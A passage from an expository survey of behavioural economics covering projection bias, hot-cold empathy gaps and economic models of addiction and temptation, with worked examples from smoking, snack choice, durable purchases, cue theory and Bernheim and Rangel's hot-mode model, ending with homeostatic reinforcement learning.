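For example, suppose a person has 100 to spend over two periods. They begin with no habit, and by the second period they are fully used to whatever they spent in the first. If v is the logarithm, the best plan is to spend 25 and then 75. A person with α = 1 ignores the change in habit and plans to spend 50 in each period, but by the second period 50 is no more than they are used to. A person with α = 0.5 spends about 30 in the first period. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of periods, projection bias leads people to plan to spend too much early and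 too little late, provided the best plan does not begin by breaking an existing habit.

As the habit grows, people also revise their plans. The 2002 paper describes someone with 60 years to live who earns 1,000 dollars for each year of work and has complete projection bias. In the first year, they plan to work for 27 years and spend 450 dollars a year. A year later, when they are used to spending 450, they plan to work for 29 years and spend 484. They keep revising their plan and end up working for all 60 years.

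Evidence that habits shape household spending is mixed. Karen Dynan's study of household food spending found no sign of them. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that projection bias could hide a real habit, because people with α = 1 spend as if they had none. That is possible, but then failing to find habits in spending data cannot count against the theory. A better test is whether people save less than they planned. Someone who gives too much weight to the present and doesn't foresee doing so will also save less than planned, but the two explanations differ when wealth is falling, because projection bias then implies that people save more than they planned.

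The same model suggests that people who are not addicted will underestimate future craving. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of American high-school students. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking five years later, and 42% were. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to still be smoking, and 80% were smoking at least half a pack. The occasional smokers made the larger error, as projection bias would imply. However, Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that both groups may simply have been too optimistic about their self-control.

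Attempts to quit smoking are harder to explain by impatience alone. Schilbach reports that in 2000, 41% of smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Withdrawal symptoms are on average worst at the start, so most of these people went through the most painful part and then started smoking again. A smoker with projection bias whose craving is low expects it to stay low and decides to quit. When a strong craving arrives, the smoker expects that to last too and gives up. This explanation fits the pattern, but the figures do not include any measure of craving when people quit or resumed smoking.

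### Durable goods

Many people own a tent or an exercise machine that they bought in a moment of enthusiasm. Suppose that such a good lasts D days and costs P, and that its value to the buyer varies randomly around an average of m̄ a day. Its true net value is Dm̄ − P. On a day when the buyer values it at m, a buyer with projection bias estimates its net value as

Dm̄ + αD(m − m̄) − P

A tent that lasts 100 days, is worth 1 a day on average and costs 110 is a bad purchase, with a net value of −10. But a buyer with α = 0.5 who values camping at 1.4 on the day they visit the shop estimates the net value at +10 and buys it. Projection bias can also prevent good purchases. If the tent cost 90, a buyer with the same α who valued camping at 0.6 that day would estimate its total value at 80 and not buy it.

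If people have only one chance to buy, they are as likely to make a bad purchase as to miss a good one. If they can return to the shop, they will tend to buy too much, because a purchase is usually harder to reverse than a decision not to buy. They can make a bad purchase after feeling enthusiastic on a single day, but they miss a good one only if they are unenthusiastic on every visit.

Loewenstein and colleagues use this result to explain why sellers try to excite and hurry customers, and why some laws let people cancel a purchase within a few days. They also mention a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier of three health clubs in New England, where members on monthly contracts paid 17 dollars per visit although they could have paid 10. DellaVigna and Malmendier attributed this to people overestimating their future self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that members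 may also have expected to stay as enthusiastic as they were on the day they joined. The contracts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because nobody recorded how enthusiastic the members were.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Hunger is a useful test of projection bias because everyone has years of practice predicting it. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Half chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Within each half, some would receive the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

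The table gives the percentage choosing an unhealthy snack in each group of 50. The last column is calculated from the number who changed their minds.

| When choosing ahead | When eating | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

When choosing a snack to eat immediately, hungry people took more unhealthy snacks than sated people did, which supports state dependence. Choices made a week ahead provide evidence of misprediction. Among people who would be in the same state when they ate, being hungry when choosing raised the share of unhealthy snacks by 19 percentage points on average, even though that day's hunger would be gone by then.

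A drive model could explain this effect if hunger pushes people towards the word "chocolate" whatever the delivery date. It would not explain why people who expected to be hungry a week later chose unhealthy snacks about 33 percentage points more often than those who expected to be sated. That hunger did not yet exist, so they must have been taking a future state into account.

The size of the misprediction depends on which choices are taken to show people's true preferences. Loewenstein and colleagues use the choices of the two groups that chose ahead and were in the same state when they chose as when they ate. In these groups, 78% and 26% chose unhealthy snacks. The shares for the groups whose state changed fall between these, as the formula implies. But if the on-the-spot choices show true preferences, hunger raised the share by only 14 percentage points, and people choosing ahead exaggerated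 its effect. However, so many people chose unhealthy snacks on the spot that hunger could not have raised the share much further.

The biggest change in the study was among people who were sated on both occasions. The share of them choosing unhealthy snacks rose from 26% to 70%. They could have predicted their later tastes from their current ones, so the change isn't due to projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Whether time-consistent people could also have made these switches is a separate question.

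The researchers used time of day as a proxy for hunger and did not measure hunger directly. People are also more tired in the late afternoon, and tiredness might make chocolate more appealing, both to eat immediately and to choose for later. If so, the result would still be projection bias, but it would involve tiredness rather than hunger.

The recovering heroin addicts in the study that Schilbach describes also named prices for an extra dose of buprenorphine the following week. The median was 35 dollars just after a scheduled dose and 60 dollars two hours before one. The 25-dollar difference was the same as for a dose later that day, so the extra week did not reduce the influence of their current state. This is evidence of misprediction, because being two hours from a dose today should not make next week's dose more valuable. However, the sample was tiny, and participants may have based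 their prices for next week on their same-day prices.

### Unpleasant work

A person who breaks a plan may have mispredicted their state or given too much weight to the present. Schilbach points out that researchers can separate these explanations only by varying both the timing of the choice and the state in which people make it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) did so over seven weeks in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. They asked 100 participants how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates.

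Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, this corresponds to a factor γ (usually written β) of about 0.83 applied to everything that is not immediate. Participants also predicted how much they would choose to do when the time came, but their predictions took little account of this preference for putting off work. This is an error in predicting the effect of delay, not the effect of a state such as tiredness.

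The evidence of projection bias is that participants chose 4–12% fewer tasks when they decided just after working. Tiredness should not affect how much work people agree to do on a later day if it will have worn off by then. However, finishing a batch of tasks may instead have reminded participants how dull the tasks were, in which case the choices they made after working may have been better informed.

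### Weather and purchases

Two studies of real purchases use the weather as a state that buyers cannot control. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) examined catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. Someone who orders a warm jacket on a freezing evening may receive it when the weather is much milder. As Schilbach explains, projection bias implies that people order more of these items on cold days. It also implies that, for a given delivery-day temperature, they are more likely to return items ordered on a colder day. The study found evidence of this bias.

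The returns are important because they suggest that some buyers regretted the order. Extra orders on cold days could just mean that the cold reminded people that they needed a coat, and those people would keep it. But cold weather might also attract less committed customers, such as people stuck at home with a catalogue, who might return more in any weather. The cold might also have made buyers overestimate how often they would wear the jacket. This would be a mistake about future states, which the formula assumes people predict correctly, though Loewenstein and colleagues say it would make little difference to their results.

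Busse and colleagues (2015) found that, after allowing for the time of year, people buy more convertibles when the weather is good and more four-wheel drives when it is bad. Since a car lasts for years, one day's weather should hardly matter. Some of these buyers may be acting sensibly. Someone who already wants a convertible may wait for a fine day to test it, and someone buying a car in a snowstorm has an immediate use for four-wheel drive. But Schilbach reports that people are also more likely to return a convertible bought on a fine day or a four-wheel drive bought on a bad one. This is hard to explain if the weather affected only the timing of purchases that people would have made anyway.

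Both studies support misprediction, and both assume state dependence, which is reasonable for jackets but may not hold in other settings. Acland and Levy (2015) studied the formation of gym habits, and März (2019) reanalysed their data. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) report in *Failures in Forecasting* that März found the basic change in attendance disappears under a more suitable statistical method. If going to the gym did not change how much people wanted to go, they had no change in taste to mispredict.

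### Sexual arousal

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) assigned male college students to answer questions either while sexually aroused, through self-stimulation, or in a neutral state. The students rated how appealing they found various sexual activities, how willing they were to do morally questionable things to obtain sex, and how willing they were to have unsafe sex. The aroused students gave higher ratings on all three topics. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changes preferences and that people cannot predict its influence on their own behaviour.

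The evidence for state dependence is more direct than the evidence for misprediction. The aroused and neutral groups were different men, so the researchers did not check anyone's prediction against his own later answers. Interpreting the difference as a prediction error requires assuming that the neutral men, if aroused, would have answered as the aroused men did. All the choices were hypothetical, and aroused men may have exaggerated what they would do. The men also seem to have completed the questionnaire at home on laptops, so the researchers had little control over the conditions.

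Imhoff and Schmidt point out that few researchers have manipulated sexual arousal experimentally, but later studies suggest that the effect is real, though perhaps smaller than in the original study. The thesis *Love on the Brain* compared arousal with anger, amusement and a neutral condition, and found that arousal affected sexual decisions less than the original study had reported. Crosby et al. (2021) review several other studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms.

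Arousal may also affect decisions unrelated to sex. In one experiment that Crosby et al. describe, men took more risks at blackjack after seeing photographs of attractive faces. A later study found greater risk-taking among aroused people of both sexes. These results support state dependence, but not the separable utility function in which each visceral factor affects the value of only one good. They do not test misprediction, since participants did not have to predict how they would play.

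### Explaining past behaviour

Empathy gaps also affect how people explain past behaviour. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren and colleagues (2006) found that people who explained past behaviour while in a hot state, such as fatigue, attributed it mainly to visceral influences, whereas people in a cold state gave more weight to other causes. This pattern held for both their own and other people's behaviour, and it persisted when the researchers told them to correct for their present condition.

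The explanations affected how people felt about themselves. Those who blamed a poor performance on a visceral factor were more satisfied with it than those who blamed their own character. A rested person who looks back on a bad day's work may therefore judge it too harshly.

These findings support the idea of an empathy gap, but they fit the formula for projection bias only loosely. The formula describes predictions of how much a good will be worth, whereas the participants were judging what had caused an action. Two groups that explain the same behaviour differently cannot both be right, but only a separate measure of fatigue's effect can show whether rested people underestimate it or tired people overestimate it. Tired people may also mention tiredness just because it is on their minds.

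Schilbach describes a related mistake, which economists call attribution bias. People who first visit a restaurant when very hungry may credit it with pleasure that was due to their hunger, and go back more often than its food warrants. In attribution bias a past state distorts how people judge a good, whereas in projection bias the present state does.

### Predicting other people

Predicting other people differs from predicting oneself, because other people may have different tastes even in the same state. Some of the evidence on projection bias mixes the two. Healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), but dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The healthy people were imagining their own lives, yet the researchers compared their answers with those of other people. Patients may also use the scale differently.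 A study of people waiting for a kidney transplant avoided comparing different people by asking the same people again a year later. Those who had received a kidney were less happy than they had predicted, and those who had not were happier than they had predicted.

Coffee mugs allow a cleaner comparison between the two tasks. People tend to demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) asked students to imagine owning a mug and predict the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the same session, the researchers then gave them the mug and asked again. At one university, 14 students predicted an average of 3.73 dollars but then asked for 5.40. At another, 22 students predicted an average of 3.27 dollars but then asked for 4.56.

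In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), people mispredicted how much others would value a mug. Owners asked for $6.37 on average to sell their mug, and people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39, although accurate guesses earned a reward. Each group's guess was a little more than halfway from its own price to the other group's actual price, which would correspond to an α of about 0.45 in the formula for both groups.

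Feedback did little to correct the mistake. In a follow-up, people bidding for an owner's mug on someone else's behalf offered too little at first, but their bids improved over five rounds. When the researchers replaced the mug with another object of similar value, the bids started too low again and improved no faster. Giving the bidders a mug of their own beforehand substantially reduced the error. This is good evidence that part of the error comes from difficulty imagining a state one is not in, though owning a mug also gives bidders some information about what owning one is like.

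Visceral states can produce similar errors. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine three hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. They may have been projecting their own thirst, but the hikers were imaginary, so we can't check whether their answers were wrong.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch designed an experiment in which they could check participants' answers. They recruited 1,566 people online for the dull task of counting symbols in a grid, with each round taking about 75 seconds. Some participants, called workers here, did either 5 or 20 rounds and then said how many more they would do for a bonus. Workers were willing to do 10.6 more rounds per dollar after 5 rounds, when they were still fresh, and 6.8 after 20, when they were tired. Fresh workers were offered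 2 dollars and tired workers 3, but Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that this difference accounts for only part of the gap. Tiredness therefore changed the workers' willingness to work, as state dependence requires.

Other participants did the same task and guessed what the workers had said, earning 50 cents for a close guess. On average, they guessed accurately about workers in their own condition. Fresh participants guessed that tired workers would do 10.2 rounds per dollar, about 50% too many. Tired participants whose first guess was about fresh workers guessed 8.4 rounds, about 21% too few.

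Fresh participants had not yet done 20 rounds and may not have known how tiring the task would become. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the tired participants' error, because they had already experienced being fresh. One group had even guessed correctly about fresh workers while fresh themselves. When they guessed again after 20 rounds, they lowered their estimate by about 19%, although they had learned nothing new about how fresh workers feel. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch regard this as some of their strongest evidence. They estimate that if projection causes an error of about 21% in both directions, uncertainty about the task could account for the other 29 percentage points of the fresh participants' error.

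Some of the guesses fit projection bias less well. Participants who first overestimated the tired workers later guessed slightly too high for the fresh workers as well, once they were tired themselves. The paper suggests that their first guess may have pulled up the second. Across all tired participants, guesses about fresh workers were only just significantly lower than those of fresh participants (p = 0.049). More people also dropped out of the 20-round condition than the 5-round one, which may have made the tired group more patient on average.

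In the same experiment, another group of fresh workers predicted their own willingness to work after 20 rounds and overestimated it by about 30%, compared with the 50% error that fresh participants made about others. This suggests that people are worse at predicting others than themselves, but both errors reflect uncertainty about the task as well as projection.

When people already have a theory about how a state affects others, they can overestimate its effect as easily as underestimate it. In the cafeteria study of hunger and generosity, outsiders guessed that hungry students had given less than either the hungry or the sated students actually gave. If the outsiders had been projecting from their own state, their estimate should have fallen between the two true figures. They may have relied on a general belief that hunger makes people selfish, or simply have thought that students are less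 generous than they are.

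## Models that add a hot mode to the utility function

People with projection bias misjudge how their tastes will change, but most economic models of addiction and temptation assume a person who foresees the change and plans for it. These models differ in how much of the resulting behaviour reflects preference. At one extreme, a heroin addict is carrying out the best plan available. At the other, a cue can make addicts take the drug even if they would prefer not to, and their preferences determine only the precautions they take.

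### Rational addiction

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, that economists should treat tastes as fixed over time and alike across people. Someone who slowly comes to love classical music looks like a counterexample. Stigler and Becker replied that people value the appreciation they get from listening, rather than the hours themselves:

appreciation = M(t, S)

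Here t is time spent listening and S is the skill built up by past listening. The value of appreciation never changes, but an hour of music produces more of it as S grows.

Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this idea to harmful drugs in 1988. Loewenstein's chapter *A Visceral Account of Addiction* describes the parallel: in both cases, consumption now affects the utility of consumption later. With time divided into periods, their model is

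U = Σₜ δᵗu(cₜ, yₜ, Sₜ), where Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Sₜ + cₜ

The person consumes cₜ of the drug and yₜ of everything else, and δ is the discount factor. The stock Sₜ sums up past use and decays at rate d. A larger stock makes the person worse off but raises the gain from consuming more of the drug. The stock is therefore an internal state, though it changes slowly and the person controls it.

Suppose that smoking is worth 3 to someone who did not smoke in the last period, and abstaining is worth 0. For someone who did smoke, smoking is worth 1 and abstaining −4. Past smoking therefore lowers both values but raises the gain from smoking over abstaining from 3 to 5. A very impatient person, with δ = 0.2, faces a price of 2.40. Starting to smoke brings them 0.60 now and a loss of 1.40 in every later period, for a discounted total of +0.25. They start, knowing that they will be worse off in every later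 period than if they had not.

If the price rises to 3, existing smokers keep smoking, because losing 2 per period (a discounted total of −2.5) is still better than the −4 of quitting. Non-smokers no longer start. The price rise has little effect at first, but the effect grows as smokers die or leave. If the government announces that the price will rise to 5 next period, people stop taking up smoking today, even though the price hasn't yet changed.

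A person in this model would pay nothing to have cigarettes put out of reach, since their later choices are the ones they planned. The model does not fit Charlie T, who went out to find heroin while thinking it was a disaster. It also gives cues no role, because seeing a lighter does not change the stock of past smoking.

### Cues that the person foresees

Laibson (2001), in *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, put cues into a rational choice model. When a person repeatedly consumes a good in the presence of a cue, the cue comes to raise the good's marginal utility, which is the extra utility from consuming a little more. A simple version gives each cue i a habit of its own:

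utility = u(c − λxᵢ)

Here c is current consumption, xᵢ is the amount the person is used to consuming when cue i is present, and λ measures how strongly that habit matters. The habit xᵢ moves towards current consumption whenever cue i is present and otherwise stays the same. Apart from having a separate habit for each cue, this is the formula Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin used for habits in general.

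For example, suppose u(z) = 2 − e⁻ᶻ and a person chooses between one drink and none. At home, where the person has no habit, drinking gives a utility of 1.63 and abstaining gives 1.00. In a bar where λx = 0.5, drinking gives 1.39 and abstaining gives 0.35. The bar lowers utility either way, but it raises the gain from drinking from 0.63 to 1.04. If a drink costs 0.80 in the same units, the person drinks in the bar but not at home. After the cost of the drink, their utility is 0.59 in the bar, compared with 1.00 at home, so they would pay up to 0.41 to stay out of the bar.

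Laibson calls this behaviour cue management and derives sudden spikes in impatience from the same mechanism. The model can also explain relapse, because months away from the bar don't weaken the habit tied to it, so the craving returns on the first visit. In Becker and Murphy's model, the stock of past consumption would have decayed during those months.

Someone who plans with this utility function gains nothing from a ban on drinking if they are still in the bar, exposed to the cue. When the cue is present, they drink because abstaining would leave them even worse off. Only commitments that remove the cue or weaken the habit attached to it are worth making.

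### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, began with the observation that people sometimes want fewer options. Their example is a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. This person may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid facing the hamburger. An ordinary utility maximiser judges a menu by its best item, so removing an inferior dish can't improve the menu.

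In the model, preferences apply to whole menus, and the value of a menu is

U(menu) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima range over the dishes on the menu. The function u ranks dishes when the person can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each dish is. At lunchtime the person chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the dish chosen.

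Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 2, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 6. The sums are 12 and 10, so the person resists the hamburger. The menu is worth 12 − 6 = 6, compared with 10 for the vegetarian dish alone, so having to resist the hamburger lowers utility by 4. If the hamburger's v rises to 9, its sum becomes 13 and the person gives in. The menu is then worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as if only the hamburger had been available.

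The function u corresponds to desired value in Loewenstein's 1996 theory, and u + v corresponds to actual value. But the gap between u and u + v does not make the person inconsistent. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime, because the person already counts the effort of resisting when picking the restaurant. They contrast this with Strotz's account, in which the morning self and the lunchtime self disagree, so removing the hamburger helps one and may hurt the other. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person is better off without it.

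An observer who sees only what someone orders for lunch can't tell whether a person who chose the vegetarian dish resisted temptation or felt none, because the order reveals only the sum u + v. Telling the two apart requires seeing how the person chooses between menus that differ by one tempting item. Such choices also separate two traits that people often lump together as willpower. The wish for commitment grows as u and v move apart, while self-control grows as u + v and v move apart, so a person can have a lot of both.

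The formula rests on the standard conditions for expected utility, applied to menus, and on a new one called Set Betweenness, which requires the value of two menus combined to lie between their separate values. This condition is restrictive because random temptation can violate it. Suppose cake overwhelms someone on half of all days and crisps on the other half. They give in half the time when the menu is salad and cake, or salad and crisps. With all three on offer they always give in, so the combined menu is worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge this problem, and exclude random temptation to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition excludes too much for a general account of temptation.

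The cost of resisting is also proportional to the gap in v. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) lets each further unit of temptation cost more to resist than the last, which seems more realistic. The model keeps Set Betweenness but has to give up independence, the condition that mixing two menus with the same third menu leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Affect, deliberation and willpower

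A person who struggles with a craving can seem to contain two decision-makers. Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Sudeep Bhatia built a model on this impression in 2015. An affective system responds to emotions and visceral factors, and a deliberative system weighs consequences. The deliberative system makes the choice, but steering away from what the affective system favours takes effort. It picks the option x that maximises

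U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)]

U is the deliberative value of an option and M is its pull on the affective system. x* is the option with the strongest pull, and h is the effort needed to overcome one unit of pull. When h is 0, the person chooses the option with the highest U. As h becomes very large, behaviour approaches that of a drive model, in which the person chooses x*.

With h = 1 and M equal to v, this is the same as the lunch example. The vegetarian dish is worth 10 − 4 = 6 after subtracting the effort of resisting, and the hamburger is worth 4. If h rises to 2 while the food and the person's hunger stay the same, the vegetarian dish is worth only 10 − 8 = 2, and the person eats the hamburger.

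The model adds to temptation preferences an explanation of what changes h, which rises with stress, distraction and depleted willpower. In a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people who were remembering a seven-digit number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering two digits. Remembering a longer number is unlikely to make cake taste better, so a change in h is the more natural explanation. The idea that willpower runs down with use has much weaker support. A 2016 replication by Martin Hagger and colleagues across 23 laboratories found almost no effect.

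We can distinguish a higher h from a stronger pull towards the hamburger only by comparing choices that involve different temptations. Hunger should raise the pull of food in particular, while a higher h should make every temptation harder to resist, including the temptation to skip work or lose one's temper.

Formally, this is still a model of preference, because the person always chooses the option with the highest total after effort is subtracted. The model has a separate term for the push that the 1996 theory left implicit, but the deliberative system weighs the effort of resisting that push and decides whether to resist.

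### A hot mode inside a plan

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that people make every choice by comparing their options. In their model, a person in a cold mode weighs all consequences, but a cue can switch them to a hot mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. While in the cold mode, the person knows this can happen and plans for it.

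The plan includes a way of life for the period. Exposure means living normally among cues, avoidance means staying away from most of them at some cost in enjoyment, and rehabilitation makes use impossible. The person's history of use puts them in an addictive state s. The value of being in state s is

V(s) = max { u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V(s⁻) + σV(s⁺)] }

and the maximum is over the available plans. The symbol u stands for the payoff from the way of life, b for the benefit of using the drug, and δ for the discount factor. The state after a period without use is s⁻, one step lower, and the state after use is s⁺, one step higher, within fixed limits. The probability of use, σ, is 1 if the person plans to use and 0 in rehabilitation. If they plan to abstain under exposure or avoidance, σ is the probability p that a cue triggers the hot mode. All the drive-like behaviour in the model enters through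 p.

A simple example has two states, "well" and "addicted". Anyone who uses is addicted in the next period, and anyone who abstains is well. Using adds a payoff of b = 4, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. Before any use, a well person gets 15 from exposure, with a 20% chance of entering a hot mode, or 14 from avoidance, with a 10% chance. Rehabilitation gives them 10. Solving the equation gives a value of 140 for being well and 130 for being addicted. The well person chooses exposure and intends to abstain. The addicted person has four plans to choose from.

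| Plan when addicted | Payoff from way of life | Chance of use | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, planning to use | 7 | 100% | 128 |
| Exposure, planning to abstain | 7 | 80% | 129 |
| Avoidance, planning to abstain | 6 | 40% | 130 |
| Rehabilitation | 1 | 0% | 127 |

For example, the figure for avoidance is 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 130) = 130. Even under avoidance, which is the best plan, the person uses 40% of the time. Each use is a mistake by their own standards, because it brings 4 now and reduces discounted future value by 0.9 × 10 = 9. The model can therefore combine a drive that ignores consequences with a plan based only on consequences.

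A more powerful cue can reduce drug use in this model. Suppose the well person's chance of entering a hot mode under exposure doubles from 20% to 40%. Avoidance becomes the better plan, and their chance of use drops to 10%. In Hull's theory, a stronger drive could only increase the behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that if cues become more powerful in every state, someone in the lowest state after first use becomes no more inclined to use, and may become less so. They also show that better rehabilitation can make people less careful beforehand, because addiction would then do them less harm.

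The model includes people who want to use the drug. If the drug's benefit were 10 instead of 4, both the well and the addicted person would plan to use every time, and removing all the cues would change nothing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in general, continual use is the best plan when cues are powerful only if it would also be the best plan when cues had no power. Anyone who wants to abstain in some state where cues could trigger use would benefit from becoming insensitive to cues.

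In the basic equation, payoffs and probabilities depend on the addictive state but not on age, so a fifty-year-old behaves like a thirty-year-old in the same state. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* notes that the model does not explicitly cover people who recover without treatment. In the proposed extension, the payoff from use can shrink with age, and past experience can strengthen cognitive control.

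### Prices, cues and commitment

The five accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about interventions.

| Model | The price rises | A cue disappears | Someone offers commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Use falls, more so over time | No effect | Worth nothing |
| Cue theory | Use falls, but people pay more when the cue is present | Craving stops until the cue returns | Worth paying for if it removes the cue or weakens its habit |
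| Temptation preferences | Use falls once u + v favours abstaining | No effect unless the cue changes v | Worth paying for, even for people who would resist |
| Affective-deliberative model | Use falls as deliberation gives weight to the cost | Resisting takes less effort | Worth paying for if it saves effort or prevents a lapse |
| Hot-mode model | No effect in the hot mode, but plans may change | Fewer hot modes | Worth paying for, even if the cue remains |

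The price prediction of the hot-mode model is the strangest. In the example, a price rise of 3 lowers the benefit of use from 4 to 1. Both people keep their plans, and use does not fall at all. The addicted person simply becomes worse off, with a value of about 122 instead of 130. Only when the rise exceeds 4.1 does the well person switch to avoidance, and it has to reach about 5.9 before the addicted person enters rehabilitation. (If the rise is a tax, the government could return the money, which would offset some of the loss.)

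A drop in sales after a price rise is therefore weak evidence against a hot mode, since people may have changed their routines to encounter fewer cues. A better test would be to change the price without warning, after the cue has appeared and with the drug within reach. The hot-mode model predicts no response to the change, while the other four models allow for one.

### Is the hot mode only another preference?

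An economist who equates preference with choice will object that a person in the hot mode prefers the drug. The objection is strong because the example works equally well without a hot mode. Suppose that a cue makes abstaining feel dreadful, with a value of −1,000, and leaves the benefit of use at 4. The person then takes the drug whenever a cue appears, to avoid that feeling. If rehabilitation keeps the cues away along with the drug, every plan in the table has the same value as before, and the person makes the same choices.

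The two descriptions do make different predictions if someone offers the addicted person a lock that blocks the drug for one period but leaves the cues in place. In the hot-mode model, exposure with the lock is worth 7 + 0.9 × 140 = 133, so the person would pay up to 3 for it. The person who finds abstaining dreadful would refuse the lock even for free, because they would face an 80% chance of craving the drug with no way to relieve the craving. The descriptions also differ on whether stopping an addict in mid-craving helps the addict.

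Alcoholics who take Antabuse accept a similar lock, since the drug makes them ill if they drink but doesn't remove bars or bottles. That favours the hot mode, although Loewenstein's explanation, that the future agony seems unreal to them, would also account for it.

Temptation preferences are a better alternative for the objector. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a limiting case, overwhelming temptation, in which the person always chooses the option with the highest v but evaluates the result by u. This person would buy the lock because it removes the drug from the menu, and so removes the temptation. The remaining difference from the hot-mode model is the response to price. Since v can rank combinations of drugs and money, a high enough price could make abstaining the more tempting option, whereas no price has that effect in the hot mode.

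The evidence on this point leans towards preference, at least for animals. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, describe rats that cross electrified grids and give up their only chance to eat that day for pulses of electrical stimulation to the brain. Although this looks compulsive, the rats are still making a trade-off, because they demand more stimulation to give up food when they are hungry.

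Defenders of the hot mode can reply that their claim is about how the choice is made. Camerer and colleagues argue that many brain processes are automatic and evolved to solve problems of survival, so the behaviour they produce need not obey the axioms of choice, and there would then be no reason to infer a preference from it. But Camerer and colleagues also list Bernheim and Rangel's model, along with Laibson's, among those that merely extend standard theory. This seems right, since everything outside the hot mode is ordinary planning.

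A less extreme model could let the probability of a hot mode fall as the price rises. This would fit the rat data and still allow for people who take precautions against themselves. But an overwhelming temptation that varies at random from day to day could produce the same choices at every price and the same demand for precautions. To distinguish the two, researchers would need evidence about how people decide, such as whether an addict who has just seen a cue takes in the price at all.

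## Drive theory rewritten as reward maximisation

A drive interrupts a plan in the hot-mode model, but it can also supply the plan's goal. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines Hull's idea that relief from a drive is rewarding with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The modeller usually decides what counts as a reward in reinforcement learning models, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the state of the body.

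### Relief as reward

An animal has to keep several internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to their set points, the levels that are best for it. Let hᵢ be the current level of variable i and gᵢ its set point, and write H for all the current levels together. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |gᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine the shape of the measure, and n = m = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. If an action changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in the drive:

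r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 100, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point (n = 2, m = 1). At level 60 the drive is 40² = 1,600. Food that adds 10 units lowers it to 30² = 900, so the reward is 700. At level 90 the same food lowers the drive from 100 to 0, so the reward is 100. At level 100 the food overshoots the set point and the reward is −100.

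This reward is a state-dependent utility function, with the food as x and the energy level as s. But the state dependence comes from a fixed ranking of energy levels, in which a level closer to 100 is always better. The ranking also sets how much utility when hungry is worth relative to utility when sated. Tripling only the reward for eating at low levels, as with the hungry line in the earlier meal example, would now change behaviour, because an agent could gain reward by starving itself and then eating. A defender of separate rankings could still reject the assumption that a single measure covers both states.

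With squared distance, the drives for different needs add up, so thirst unrealistically has no effect on the value of food. With straight-line distance, thirst lowers it. For someone 40 units short of energy, 10 units of food are worth 10 if they are not thirsty and about 7.6 if they are also 30 units short of water. But straight-line distance makes food equally valuable at every level of hunger when the person has no other need. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes food more valuable as hunger increases and less valuable as thirst increases. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

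The model also implies risk aversion. In the squared-distance example, at level 60, a certain 10 units of food is worth 700, while an even chance of 20 units or nothing is worth 600.

### Why maximising relief keeps the body stable

An agent that counted relief as a gain but ignored the hunger before it could do well by going hungry on purpose. Keramati and Gutkin's reward rules this out, because getting hungrier costs as much as the later relief earns. The general result follows from splitting the reward at each step into two parts, where γ is the discount factor:

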